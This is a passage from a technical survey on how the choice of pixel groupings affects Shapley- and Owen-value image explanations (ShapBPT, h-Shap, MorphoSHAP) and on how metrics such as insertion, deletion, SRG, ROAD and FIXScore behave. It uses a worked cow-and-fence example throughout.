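The head, body and fence from the discussion of contextual distractors have a three-way joint effect of −0.6. As separate units, the head and body got 0.25 each and the fence got 0.1. With the head and body merged, the cow gets 0.6 and the fence gets zero, which happens to match the least core's answer. A developer who adds the head and body scores from the finer map would get only 0.5 for the cow. The difference of 0.1 arises because the fence changes the joint effect of the head and body, not because either map was computed incorrectly.

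Neither total is the one correct measure of the group. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) gives both the formula for a merged group and another measure, the Union Shapley value. This value adds up $\Delta(Q)/|Q|$ over every set $Q$ that includes at least one member of the group, counting each set once. When the classifier needs all three parts of the cow, the head and body together score 1/3 by the Union Shapley value, 1/2 as a merged unit and 2/3 as a sum.

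LIME, by contrast, gives Banzhaf values when all altered copies have equal weight, and merging two units always preserves the sum of their Banzhaf values. In the example where any two parts suffice, the head and body get 1/2 each and the merged unit gets 1. But the legs' score still falls from 1/2 to 0, so the total over all units falls from 3/2 to 1. Merging three units at once may not preserve the sum of their values.

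Two maps of the same photograph can therefore show different scores for the cow if one uses superpixels and the other uses object masks, even when both contain exact Shapley values. The difference alone is no reason to prefer either map.

### The Owen value

In 1977, the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a way to keep the totals consistent. The *Owen value* first divides the credit among groups, treating each group as a single unit, and then divides each group's credit among its members. It averages a unit's effect over only the orders in which each group's members appear consecutively.

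For a partition of the units into groups $T_1, \dots, T_m$, with unit $i$ in group $T_j$, which has $t_j$ members, Rashid and colleagues write it as

$$\Omega_i = \sum_{H \subseteq M \setminus \{j\}} \; \sum_{S \subseteq T_j \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{m\binom{m-1}{|H|}} \cdot \frac{1}{t_j\binom{t_j-1}{|S|}} \bigl[v(Q_H \cup S \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_H \cup S)\bigr]$$

where $M$ is the set of group numbers and $Q_H$ contains all the units of the groups in $H$. Units from $i$'s own group can be visible in any combination, but every other group is either completely visible or completely hidden.

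If the head and body form a group, only the four of the six orders that keep them together remain. When any two parts suffice, the head and body each get 1/2 and the legs get 0. When all three are necessary, the head and body each get 1/4 and the legs get 1/2. In both cases the group's total equals its score as a merged unit, so a developer can divide a region without changing its total. DSEG-LIME's second round lacks this property because it fits a new linear model to the smaller units.

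The Owen value makes the coarse and fine versions of an explanation agree only within one grouping, and it cannot show which grouping is right. For example, if any two of the head, body and legs are enough for the prediction, the head gets 1/2 when it is grouped with the body but 0 when the body and legs form the group.

The ear tag's pixels can replace each other, yet their Shapley values sum to 0.4. This counts against the argument in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) that images need the Owen value because ordinary Shapley values give near-zero scores to such pixels.

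Parts of a group can have nonzero Owen values even if the group as a whole never changes the score. Zhou and colleagues also state, incorrectly, that every member of such a group gets zero. A group might contain the cow's flank, worth +0.3, and the horse's muzzle, worth −0.3. If their effects add, the group has no effect, but the Owen value still gives the two parts +0.3 and −0.3. This is useful because a program that divides the group can then find both pieces of evidence.

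Grouping also saves computation. With 50 units there are about $10^{15}$ coalitions. If the units form two groups, each with five subgroups of five units, fewer than 10,000 coalitions are enough to compute every Owen value exactly.

### Dividing regions in two

With groups inside groups, the image becomes a tree. The whole photograph is at the top, each region below it divides into smaller ones, and single pixels are at the bottom. ShapBPT, the method of Rashid and colleagues, divides each region in two. Let $T$ be a region containing pixel $i$, and let $Q$ be the pixels outside $T$ that are currently visible. If $T$ divides into $T_1$ and $T_2$, with $i$ in $T_1$, the score is

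$$\Omega_i(Q, T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2,\, T_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q,\, T_1)$$

If the program does not divide $T$ any further, the score is

$$\Omega_i(Q, T) = \frac{1}{|T|}\bigl[v(Q \cup T) - v(Q)\bigr]$$

The first formula averages over two cases, with the other half of the region visible and with it hidden. The second measures the effect of revealing $T$ and divides it evenly among the pixels. The calculation starts with $Q$ empty and $T$ equal to the whole image.

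For the cow and fence, the first division separates the animal from the fence and the second separates its head from its body. The program reveals the head in four situations:

| Already visible | Score before | Score after | Effect of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Body | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Fence | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fence and body | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The average is 0.3. The body also gets 0.3, so the cow's total is 0.6, the same as before the program divided it.

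Each further level doubles both the number of regions and the number of situations in which the program must test each one, so the number of classifier runs is of order $4^d$ at depth $d$. A complete tree requires exactly $\tfrac{2}{3}(4^d - 1)$ runs beyond the first two, which are for the full and blank images. That is 2 runs for one level, 10 for two and 42 for three. The documentation of SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley explanations, describes this growth as quadratic in the number of features. Quadratic growth is much slower than exponential growth, but reaching every pixel of a 224 by 224 image would still take about 1.7 billion runs.

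ShapBPT therefore works with a fixed number of classifier runs, typically 100, 500 or 1,000. Each split uses two. If the runs were spread evenly, 1,000 would complete only five levels, leaving 32 regions with an average of about 1,570 pixels each. Rashid and colleagues instead describe a rule that divides, at each step, the region whose pixels have the highest total score. Background that contributes little stays in large pieces, and the runs are used on the area around the evidence.

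The rule can miss regions whose scores cancel out. A region containing the cow's flank and the horse's muzzle has a total of zero, so the program may never divide it. The paper's pseudocode instead divides the regions with the largest weight first, and the weight halves at each split. Taken literally, this would expand the tree level by level regardless of the scores. It would divide more of the empty background, but it would also divide the region containing the flank and muzzle.

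When the budget runs out, each region not yet divided keeps a single total. SHAP's example notebook *Partition explainer* notes that this works well for images, where it makes sense to credit a contiguous area, but can be undesirable for columns in a table. With an infinite budget, the order in which regions are divided would not affect the scores, but the choice of tree still would.

### Trees made of rectangles

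The simplest tree ignores the picture's content. SHAP's partition explainer cuts the image in half across its longer side, then cuts each half in the same way, down to single pixels if the budget allows. Like the lines of a fixed grid, these cuts can split an object. If the first cut runs through the cow, no later cut can rejoin the two parts, and tracing the cow's outline takes many small rectangles.

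Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, also use rectangles but search them differently. Their method, h-Shap, works as follows:

1. It divides the image into four quadrants and computes their exact Shapley values, which takes 16 classifier runs.
2. It discards every quadrant whose score is not above a chosen threshold, often zero.
3. It divides each remaining quadrant into four and repeats the calculation, with everything outside that quadrant hidden.
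4. It stops at a minimum size and gives all the remaining pieces equal scores.

One step of h-Shap produces the same regions as two rounds of halving. h-Shap needs at most $16k\log_4 n$ runs, where $n$ is the number of pixels and $k$ is the number of relevant pieces at the end. For a single relevant pixel in a 256 by 256 image, the limit is 128 runs.

The saving depends on the strong assumption that any one relevant piece is enough for a positive answer from the classifier. This suits a classifier that detects whether a blood sample contains any infected cells. Teneggi and colleagues prove that h-Shap gives exact Shapley values under this assumption. h-Shap fails badly if the classifier needs evidence from two quadrants together. Each quadrant then gets a positive score in the first step, but when the program examines either one with the other hidden, nothing inside it has any effect, so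 the search ends without finding any evidence.

Teneggi and colleagues tested h-Shap on three suitable tasks: finding crosses among simple shapes, infected cells in blood smears and green traffic lights in street scenes. It located the targets more accurately than other Shapley-based methods and was 10 to 100 times faster. On the blood smears, its maps failed when the minimum piece size was 5 by 5 pixels, because the classifier could not recognise an infected cell from a piece that small.

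### Trees that follow colour

ShapBPT uses a *binary partition tree*, which a program builds from the bottom up. Every pixel starts as its own region. The program repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest merging distance until one region covers the whole image. The distance between regions $T_i$ and $T_j$ is

$$\mathrm{dist}(T_i, T_j) = c^2 \cdot a \cdot \sqrt{p}$$

where $a$ and $p$ are the area and perimeter of the merged region. To get $c^2$, the program takes the difference between the highest and lowest value in each colour channel of the merged region, squares the three differences and adds them up.

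Suppose merging two brown patches on the cow gives a region with a colour range of 20 in every channel, so $c^2$ is 1,200. One of them also borders a green patch of the same size and shape as the other brown patch. Merging the brown patch with the green one would give ranges of 20, 90 and 40, so $c^2$ would be 10,100. The second distance is more than eight times the first, so the two brown patches merge earlier. The area term favours merging small regions first, which keeps the tree balanced, and the perimeter term discourages ragged outlines.

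The splits going down the tree tend to follow visible edges. One of the first might separate the cow from the grass, while halving regions might take many steps to do the same. Unlike a fixed set of superpixels, the tree also lets the program divide any region further. But the order of the merges depends only on colour and shape, so a brown horse and a brown cow may end up in the same branch.

Rashid and colleagues tested the distance formula on 100 photographs with a budget of 100 runs. Removing the colour term lowered the best overlap between the explanation and the object's outline by 24.4%, while removing the perimeter term lowered it by 3.8%. They did not test the formula without the area term because removing it unbalanced the trees. These results show only that the formula helps find objects.

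Zhou and colleagues use the classifier's scores to build the tree in their method, O-Shap. The method first divides the image along detected edges, then merges neighbouring regions that the classifier scores similarly when each is shown alone. Zhou and colleagues want a region to count as positive evidence whenever one of its parts does, and they offer a proof that their tree guarantees this.

The proof assumes that a merged region's score is the average of its parts' scores, which is not generally true of classifiers. In the cow example, the head and body each score 0 alone but 1 together. Regions with similar scores can therefore play different roles. The tree also ends with the whole image, so regions with different scores must eventually merge.

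On ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, O-Shap's average overlap with the objects was 0.338, compared with 0.278 for SHAP and 0.225 for h-Shap. In a test against rectangular boxes around the objects, however, O-Shap scored 0.471, below SHAP at 0.615 and h-Shap at 0.494. Zhou and colleagues compared their tree with axis-aligned and SLIC trees only through example pictures, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the tree.

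### How ShapBPT performed

Rashid and colleagues compared the colour tree with SHAP's axis-aligned tree, LIME and several gradient methods in seven experiments.

| Task | Model explained | Images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | ResNet-50 | 574 |
| ImageNet objects | A formula for the visible share of the object | 574 |
| ImageNet objects | Swin transformer | 621 |
| ImageNet objects | ViT-B/16 | 593 |
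| Detecting objects in COCO | YOLO11s | 274 |
| Hair colour and eyeglasses in portraits | Convolutional network | 400 |
| Defects in hazelnuts | Anomaly detector | 280 |

The experiments measured insertion, deletion and two kinds of overlap with the object's outline. On average, the colour tree scored better than the axis-aligned tree, and even with 100 runs it scored better than most other methods. On ResNet-50, however, the axis-aligned tree had a slightly better insertion score, although its deletion score was worse. The paper's significance tests show that the methods' averages are not all equal, but they do not test whether the colour tree is better than its nearest competitor.

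The experiment with the formula compares the trees most clearly. Because the formula is additive, exact Owen values for the pixels would be the same on any tree and, according to SHAP's documentation, equal to the ordinary Shapley values. Any difference between the trees must therefore come from stopping early. Rashid and colleagues raised the budget from 100 to 2,000 runs and found that the axis-aligned tree needed a much larger budget to match the colour tree. This shows that grouping pixels by colour is efficient when the evidence coincides exactly with the object.

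In the user study, 20 graduate students with a technical background in machine learning ranked four unlabelled maps for each of four images, from most to least helpful. This gave 80 rankings.

| Method | Ranked first | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| Axis-aligned tree | 6% | 3.24 |

Participants strongly preferred the colour tree to the axis-aligned one ($p = 0.00008$). The comparisons with Grad-CAM ($p = 0.079$) and LIME ($p = 0.092$) were not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants said they liked the maps because they were crisp and had little noise. As in the studies of object masks, these preferences measure readability.

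### Nested shapes as units

In a tree of Owen values, a region's score is the sum of its parts' scores, and the region and its parts are never separate players in the same calculation. MorphoSHAP, which Prabhakaran and colleagues introduced in September 2026, instead gives separate Shapley values to a shape and to the smaller shapes inside it.

The shapes come from the *tree of shapes*. For every brightness level, an algorithm finds the connected areas that are darker than that level and those that are at least as bright, then fills any holes in them. Any two of the resulting shapes are either nested or separate. The program labels each shape by size, on an eight-level scale, and by form, such as "circle" or "elongated". KernelSHAP then estimates the shapes' Shapley values from 1,024 coalitions, replacing hidden shapes with grey.

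In MorphoSHAP, a pixel stays visible if any shape containing it is present. The program never hides the background outside the shapes, which leaves a remainder, and the heatmap adds up the scores of nested shapes, which creates an overlap. The map therefore does not divide the classifier's full score among the pixels.

To limit redundancy, the program discards a shape if it overlaps with the shapes already chosen by more than 50%, so this limit helps determine which nested shapes are kept as units. In a test on 200 images, raising the limit to 90% improved the insertion score from 0.875 to 0.902 and the deletion score from 0.244 to 0.213, but more than doubled the running time.

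The labels make it possible to explain a result in words, such as "a large elongated structure", and to compare shapes across photographs. They are not fully reliable, though. On traffic signs, whose true shape is known, the better of two labelling methods found and named the correct shape in 74% of cases. The paper's summaries for whole classes are also inconsistent. For street signs, rectangles are the leading shape in 46.2% of cases according to the text, but 10% according to the table.

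Prabhakaran and colleagues compared MorphoSHAP with other methods on ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. These are their average scores on ImageNet:

| Units | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SLIC superpixels with KernelSHAP | 0.223 | 0.736 |
| Axis-aligned tree | 0.280 | 0.847 |
| Colour tree (ShapBPT) | 0.175 | 0.792 |
| MorphoSHAP | 0.126 | 0.876 |

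MorphoSHAP leads on both measures, but its own curves add or remove a whole shape at each step, so its scores are hard to compare with those of methods that use other units. The two trees are easier to compare, because they share the same scoring rule. The colour tree does better on deletion and the axis-aligned tree on insertion. The two measures disagreed about the trees on the other four datasets as well:

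| Dataset | Deletion, axis-aligned | Deletion, colour | Insertion, axis-aligned | Insertion, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.843 | 0.811 |
| Satellite images | 0.384 | 0.330 | 0.683 | 0.633 |
| Birds on land or water | 0.280 | 0.292 | 0.889 | 0.907 |
| Tissue samples | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.552 | 0.452 |

For the birds, the colour tree does better on insertion and worse on deletion, the reverse of the pattern elsewhere. One possible reason for the pattern elsewhere is that a rectangle reveals part of an object with its surroundings, which may help a network recognise it on a grey canvas. A region that follows the outline removes the object more precisely, which helps on deletion.

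The ranking of the two trees also depends on the network. On ImageNet, the axis-aligned tree had the better insertion score for ResNet-50 (0.869 against 0.802), but the colour tree scored better on both measures for ViT-B/16, with 0.866 against 0.771 on insertion. A simple mean of the three networks' insertion scores is 0.800 for the colour tree and 0.794 for the axis-aligned tree, which reverses the order in the main table. The published averages are closer to the ResNet-50 results, so they may give that network more weight. At least on ImageNet, then, whether the two measures disagree depends on how the networks' scores are averaged.

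MorphoSHAP's remainder is a particular problem for the bird dataset, where the background is correlated with the type of bird. Any water outside the extracted shapes gets no score, even if the classifier relies on it.

Prabhakaran and colleagues also ran a user study with 43 people (42 according to the appendix) and 150 ImageNet photographs. In the first task, participants saw only the part of a photograph that a method ranked highest and chose the photograph's class from a list. They were right 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP, 91.7% with Grad-CAM, 85.6% with ShapBPT and 81.6% with the axis-aligned tree. The visible area was always the size of MorphoSHAP's top-ranked shape, so no other method could reveal more of the picture, but only MorphoSHAP was sure to show one of its units whole.

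In the second task, participants saw the original photograph with its correct label and chose the one or two maps that explained it best. They favoured MorphoSHAP in 60.1% of trials, ShapBPT in 24.6% and Grad-CAM in 15.2%. Neither task measures faithfulness. For example, few people could name a bird from a patch of water, even if the classifier had relied on the water.

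## Testing whether one choice of units is better than another

MorphoSHAP had better insertion and deletion scores than superpixels, but its shapes also differ from superpixels in size. Size alone can change both scores, even if the boundaries are no better and the attributions are meaningless.

### How unit size changes the curves

Suppose a grid divides a photograph into 100 equal cells, a cow fills exactly four of them, and a classifier outputs 1 for "cow" if at least one of those four cells is visible and 0 otherwise. One developer uses the 100 cells as units. Another joins them in groups of four to make 25 units, one of which contains exactly the cow. Both hide or reveal one unit at a time and draw the curve by joining the classifier's outputs at successive steps with straight lines.

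If the units get random scores, they are removed in random order. With the large units, the class score drops when the cow's unit is removed, on average halfway through. With the small units, it drops only when the last of the four cow cells is removed, on average after about 80% of the image is gone.

| Units | Attribution scores | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
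|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 small | Random | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 25 large | Random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 100 small | Correct | 0.035 | 0.995 | 0.96 |
| 25 large | Correct | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

With random scores, the large units look much better than the small ones on deletion and much worse on insertion, although neither map contains any information about the classifier. The order on both metrics is the same with correct scores.

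Large units can also score worse on deletion. If the classifier responds only to the cell with the cow's head, correct attribution scores give a deletion score of 0.005 for the small units and 0.02 for the large ones. This difference reflects a real loss of precision, because the large unit covers four times the area of the evidence.

Unit size matters even more when a test removes a fixed number of units. DSEG-LIME's deletion check, for example, removes up to three. Three of the large units cover 12% of the photograph, while three of the small ones cover 3%.

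Matching the number of units, as the DSEG-LIME experiments did, only partly helps. One partition might divide an image into 25 equal units of 4% each, while another has a sky unit that fills 40% and 24 units of 2.5% each. Removing the top-ranked unit could then hide ten times as much of the image in the second partition as in the first. Hiding the same area at each step avoids this, but it requires splitting the sky, and the attribution doesn't determine which part of the sky to hide first.

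### Random scores on the same units

A simple control is to keep the units, the fill and the classifier, shuffle the attribution scores among the units, and repeat the test many times. The gap between the real and shuffled results measures how much the scores contribute. In the cow example, correct scores improve deletion by 0.77 for the small units and 0.48 for the large ones, and they improve insertion by 0.19 and 0.48. Neither deletion nor insertion alone gives a fair comparison, because a high curve for the shuffled scores leaves more room for improvement on deletion and less on insertion. The two improvements add up to 0.96 for both sizes.

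Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, propose a measure that combines the two in this way. The program removes units from most to least important, then starts again with the full image and removes them from least to most important. If $A_{\text{most}}$ and $A_{\text{least}}$ are the areas under the two curves, the *symmetric relevance gain* is

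$$\text{SRG} = A_{\text{least}} - A_{\text{most}}$$

Removing the least important units first is insertion in reverse, so SRG equals the insertion score minus the deletion score when both use the same fill. Random importance scores give an SRG of zero on average.

Blücher and colleagues ranked several pixel attribution methods on 100 ImageNet photographs, averaging the pixel scores within each superpixel. They repeated the ranking in 40 setups, which combined four numbers of superpixels (from 25 to 5,000), five ways of filling in removed superpixels and two versions of ResNet-50. Removing the most important superpixels first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23. Symmetric relevance gain (SRG), which combines the results of both removal orders, produced only seven, which differed mainly in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom.

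Ordinary rankings can disagree severely. In one comparison of three methods, with the most important units removed first, Integrated Gradients ranked first when the gaps were filled from random training photographs and last when a diffusion model inpainted them. A researcher could therefore choose a setup that favours a particular method. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* demonstrates this manipulation on several datasets and proposes ranking methods across many settings instead of one.

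SRG's stability is good evidence that it can be used to compare scoring methods on the same units. It is weaker evidence that SRG can be used to compare units, because the rankings were of scoring methods, and the 40 setups varied the number of superpixels but not their shape. SRG still depends on unit size when a unit is larger than the evidence. If only the cow's head matters, correct scores give an SRG of 0.99 for the small units and 0.96 for the large ones.

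Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, ran a random-score control on concepts instead of image regions. A concept here is a direction in the network's internal features that may correspond to something recognisable, such as a wheel. They took an explanation that reproduced the network's last layer exactly and replaced its concepts' importance scores with random numbers. One earlier measure of faithfulness still gave a perfect result, because it reconstructs the network's features from the concepts and ignores the importance scores. On Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, the rank correlation fell from 1 to 0.13. A test of image units could have the same flaw as the earlier measure if it responds to the units but hardly to their scores.

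### The hole left by a removed object

When the program greys out the cow, the cow-shaped hole may account for some of the 0.25 that the grass scores. Suppose it accounts for 0.15. With a fill that left no trace, the grass alone would score 0.10, and the Shapley values would be 0.70 for the cow and 0.20 for the grass, instead of 0.625 and 0.275. The hole therefore shifts 0.075 from the cow to the grass, and the values still sum to 0.90.

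Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much the shape of a mask can reveal about an image's class. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, and eight attribution methods based on Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. They made a binary mask of the most important pixels in each photograph, then trained a ResNet-18 to predict the class from these masks alone. With masks from one method, the ResNet-18 reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full images.

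This kind of leak is most serious in tests that retrain the classifier after removing pixels. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, and the test removes the object because a correct attribution map marks it as important. The retrained classifier can learn to infer the side from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the correct map scores badly. A classifier that has not been retrained cannot learn this cue, but it may recognise a silhouette from its ordinary training.

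Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD (Remove and Debias), makes the hole harder to detect by replacing each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours and adding a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. If some neighbours are hidden too, the program solves for all the missing values together.

With a fixed fill and retraining, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings, with a correlation of −0.01. The new fill raised the correlation to 0.61. It also made the rankings with and without retraining similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining, which cut computation by about 99%.

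*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses ROAD to reduce leakage, reporting it alongside insertion and deletion for three ImageNet classifiers. But ROAD may work less well for object masks. Rong and colleagues checked how well its fill disguised randomly chosen pixels, most of which have visible neighbours unless much of the image is missing. If a whole cow were removed, averaging neighbours would fill the hole with a smooth patch whose outline might still be recognisable.

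### How the fill interacts with the shape of the units

Blücher and colleagues also measured how well a classifier still recognises images as units are removed at random. They recorded the average score for the originally predicted class and varied one choice at a time. The typical spread in this average was 0.188 between ways of filling the removed units, 0.074 between numbers of units, 0.055 between networks and 0.037 between unit shapes. To compare shapes, they used squares, two settings of SLIC and regions from Segment Anything, on images with about 75 units each.

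The shape of the units mattered least, and its effect depended on how the hidden units were filled in. With simple fills, the class score stayed higher when the hidden units were Segment Anything's regions. Blücher and colleagues connect this to the leakage that Rong and colleagues found. With inpainting, the score fell as the units became more irregular, because the inpainting programs had trouble blending object-shaped patches into their surroundings. These results concern how much information survives removal, so they do not show which shapes give more faithful explanations.

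The effect of size also depended on the fill. When the same share of the image was missing, the class score stayed higher for large units than for small ones with simple fills, but lower with inpainting. The invented classifier in the grid example ignores grey cells, but a real network can react to them, which is the missingness bias described earlier. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found a related problem by including random masks in a comparison of attribution methods. Removing isolated pixels lowers the class score partly because the altered image looks unlike the training data, whatever information the pixels carried. Maps made of scattered small units can therefore do well on deletion even if those units carried little information.

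Filling each unit with its own average colour makes the comparison especially unequal. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) divided each of 100 ImageNet photographs into 5 to 40 SLIC regions and hid random selections of them with eight kinds of fill. Average colour changed the prediction least, and its difference from the other fills grew with the number of regions, because smaller regions are more uniform. For one photograph of an Eskimo dog, the classifier gave the correct class a probability of 83%. When all but one region was hidden, the probability was still 77% with average colours but fell to 9% with black.

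Blur has a similar problem. It can erase an ear tag but leaves large smooth areas almost unchanged, so the grass or the sky may seem unimportant only because most of it is still there.

Inpainting avoids the grey holes but can introduce new evidence. In *Explaining an image classifier's decisions using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen compared ordinary LIME, which greys out superpixels, with a version that inpaints them. Across 100,000 altered copies, the classifier's predictions for greyed-out images were concentrated in a few classes, such as "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze", while its predictions for inpainted images were spread nearly evenly. Inpainting also made LIME's heatmaps more stable between runs with different random samples. The rank correlation between heatmaps rose from 0.57 to 0.67 with 50 superpixels and from 0.16 to 0.38 with 150.

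However, the inpainting program worked much better on objects than on backgrounds. Agarwal and Nguyen tested it on 50 photographs of birds. Removing the bird gave realistic pictures, but when they removed the background, the program filled it with feathers and beaks copied from the bird. For the cow on grass, the copy meant to show only the cow would also contain extra pieces of cow where the grass had been. A partition that includes background makes such copies unavoidable. They used DeepFill-v1, and a newer inpainting model might make fewer of these mistakes.

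### Changing one step at a time

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, separated the choice of units from the other steps of a removal-based method. They started with RISE and tested more than 300 combinations of these choices:

- *Units*: a grid of 7 by 7 squares, or SLIC with 49 starting centres.
- *Edges*: two ways of fading the fill towards the border of a hidden unit, of which only Gaussian smoothing works with SLIC.
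- *Sampling*: which units to hide together, and how many altered copies to make.
- *Scoring rule*: five formulas, including those of LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE.
- *Final map*: one score for each unit, or a blend in which pixels near a border take part of their score from the neighbouring unit.

They explained the top prediction of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which took nearly a billion classifier runs. The table gives SRG, in percent, for maps made with Gaussian smoothing, averaged over the sampling methods and networks.

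| Units | Final map | LIME | KernelSHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | One score per unit | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Grid | Blended | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC | One score per unit | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC | Blended | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

Replacing the grid with SLIC raised SRG by 2.2 to 2.9 points when each unit had a single score, while the three scoring rules differed by at most 1.2 points. With blended maps, SLIC's advantage shrank to 1.0–1.6 points, not much more than the largest difference between the scoring rules. Replacing RISE's original smoothing with a Gaussian filter on the grid made little difference, changing the results by at most 0.3 points.

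Sampling mattered far more than any of these. With RISE's rule, increasing the number of random copies from 50 to at least 4,000 raised the average SRG from 16.0 to 25.6. With the same larger number of copies, choosing them in an order similar to KernelSHAP's default gave only 17.8. Someone comparing two published methods can therefore mistake a gain from better sampling for a gain from better units.

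This comparison is useful because the grid and SLIC had about the same number of units and used the same scoring rules. But the test removed pixels in nine large steps, each covering the area of about five units, and the order of pixels with equal scores was arbitrary. Blending gives the pixels within a unit different scores, so part of its benefit may come from avoiding these ties. Pihlgren and Främling themselves question whether such measures can compare different types of attribution map. They did not test object masks or panoptic regions.

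Newer work also treats the size of units as a source of error. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with 64 superpixels and searches for the order that best preserves the classifier's score. To avoid splitting the evidence across small regions, one of its methods first tests larger groups, singly and in pairs, then uses the best group to start a search over the original superpixels. This start improves insertion and deletion results over the same search without it, but all the maps use the same 64 superpixels, and the search optimises nearly the same quantity that insertion measures. The results therefore support searching at more than one scale but do not show which partition is best.

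### Maps that look right

A map's overlap with an object's outline and people's preference for the map show how readable it is, not how faithfully it reflects the model. Object-shaped units also do better on both measures even when their attribution scores are wrong.

Object masks have an advantage over superpixels even when the scores are random. If the units are the cow and the grass, random scores rank the cow first half the time. The highlighted area then matches the cow's outline perfectly, with a Jaccard index of 1. The other half of the time the index is 0, so the average is 0.5. Suppose instead that 50 equal superpixels cover the photograph, with 15 on the cow and 35 on the grass. Highlighting 15 of them at random gives an average index of about 0.18, and the chance of picking exactly the 15 on the cow is less than one in two trillion. The object masks do better because the segmentation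 program has already outlined the cow.

The shape of the units may also explain why people preferred the maps of Explain Any Concept, DSEG-LIME and ShapBPT. To test this, a study could ask participants to choose between the real maps and maps with shuffled scores. If participants often preferred a shuffled map that highlighted the main object, they would be responding to the shape of the units.

Overlap becomes a better test when researchers build the classifier themselves. In *AttributionLab* (2023), Zhang, Li and colleagues set a neural network's weights by hand so that it counted pixels of certain colours. They therefore knew that every pixel in the coloured patches mattered and that the plain background did not. They ran LIME with three segmentation methods and measured the results by F1 score, which is high only if a map covers most of the relevant pixels and few others. LIME scored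 below 0.5 with Felzenszwalb's method, between 0.5 and 0.6 with Quickshift, and above 0.6 with Segment Anything.

This is direct evidence that the choice of units affects faithfulness when the scoring method stays the same. The test also favours Segment Anything, because the relevant pixels form distinct patches of uniform colour. If the network had counted pixels in one corner of each patch, whole-patch units would have been too large.

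Zhang and colleagues also compared the usual tests, insertion and deletion, with the known answer. They ranked attribution methods by each test and by agreement with the pixels that counted in favour of the class. For insertion, the rank correlation was 0.42, and it fell to 0.02 when they made the network respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours. For deletion, it fell from 0.61 to 0.47. Trained networks often respond unpredictably to altered images, so a small lead on either test is weak evidence for a choice of units.

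Another way to avoid misleading holes is to generate images in which a part is actually missing. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) provides a synthetic dataset that lets researchers remove individual object parts and test explanations part by part. The dataset is better suited to comparing whole objects with their parts than to comparing real backgrounds.

### Agreement with experts' groupings

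Experts may want units that match the concepts of their field, such as organs in an X-ray. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) measures this agreement on six datasets. Three contain images: photographs from gallbladder surgery, chest X-rays, and maps of matter in the universe. The other three contain astronomical time series or text.

For the surgery photographs and X-rays, the benchmark compares each unit $U$ with every expert region $E$ and keeps the best Jaccard index. If $G_p$ is the set of units that contain pixel $p$, the score of that pixel is

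$$s(p) = \frac{1}{|G_p|}\sum_{U \in G_p} \max_E \frac{|U \cap E|}{|U \cup E|}$$

*FIXScore* is the average score over all pixels. A pixel outside every unit scores zero, so the metric penalises gaps in coverage but allows units to overlap. The matter maps have no outlined regions, so the benchmark checks whether a unit consists mainly of voids (large empty areas) or mainly of clusters (dense areas), which are features cosmologists look for.

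| Units | Surgery | Chest X-rays | Matter maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image as one unit | 0.465 | 0.215 | 0.548 |
| Random groups | 0.108 | 0.043 | 0.551 |
| Square patches | 0.033 | 0.100 | 0.556 |
| Quickshift | 0.266 | 0.342 | 0.549 |
| Watershed | 0.281 | 0.145 | 0.559 |
| Segment Anything | 0.364 | 0.315 | 0.552 |

No method led on all three datasets. Segment Anything did best among the segmentation methods on the surgery photographs, but treating the whole photograph as one unit did better. Quickshift led on the X-rays. On the matter maps, random groups did about as well as any segmentation method, so that test hardly distinguished between them.

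The whole-image result shows how strongly FIXScore depends on the size of the units. If the expert regions are the cow (30% of the image) and the grass (70%), a single unit covering the photograph has a Jaccard index of 0.7 with the grass, so its FIXScore is 0.7. Fifty equal superpixels that never cross the boundary between cow and grass score only 0.04, because each covers a small part of its region. Yet only the superpixels could show that the classifier relies on the grass.

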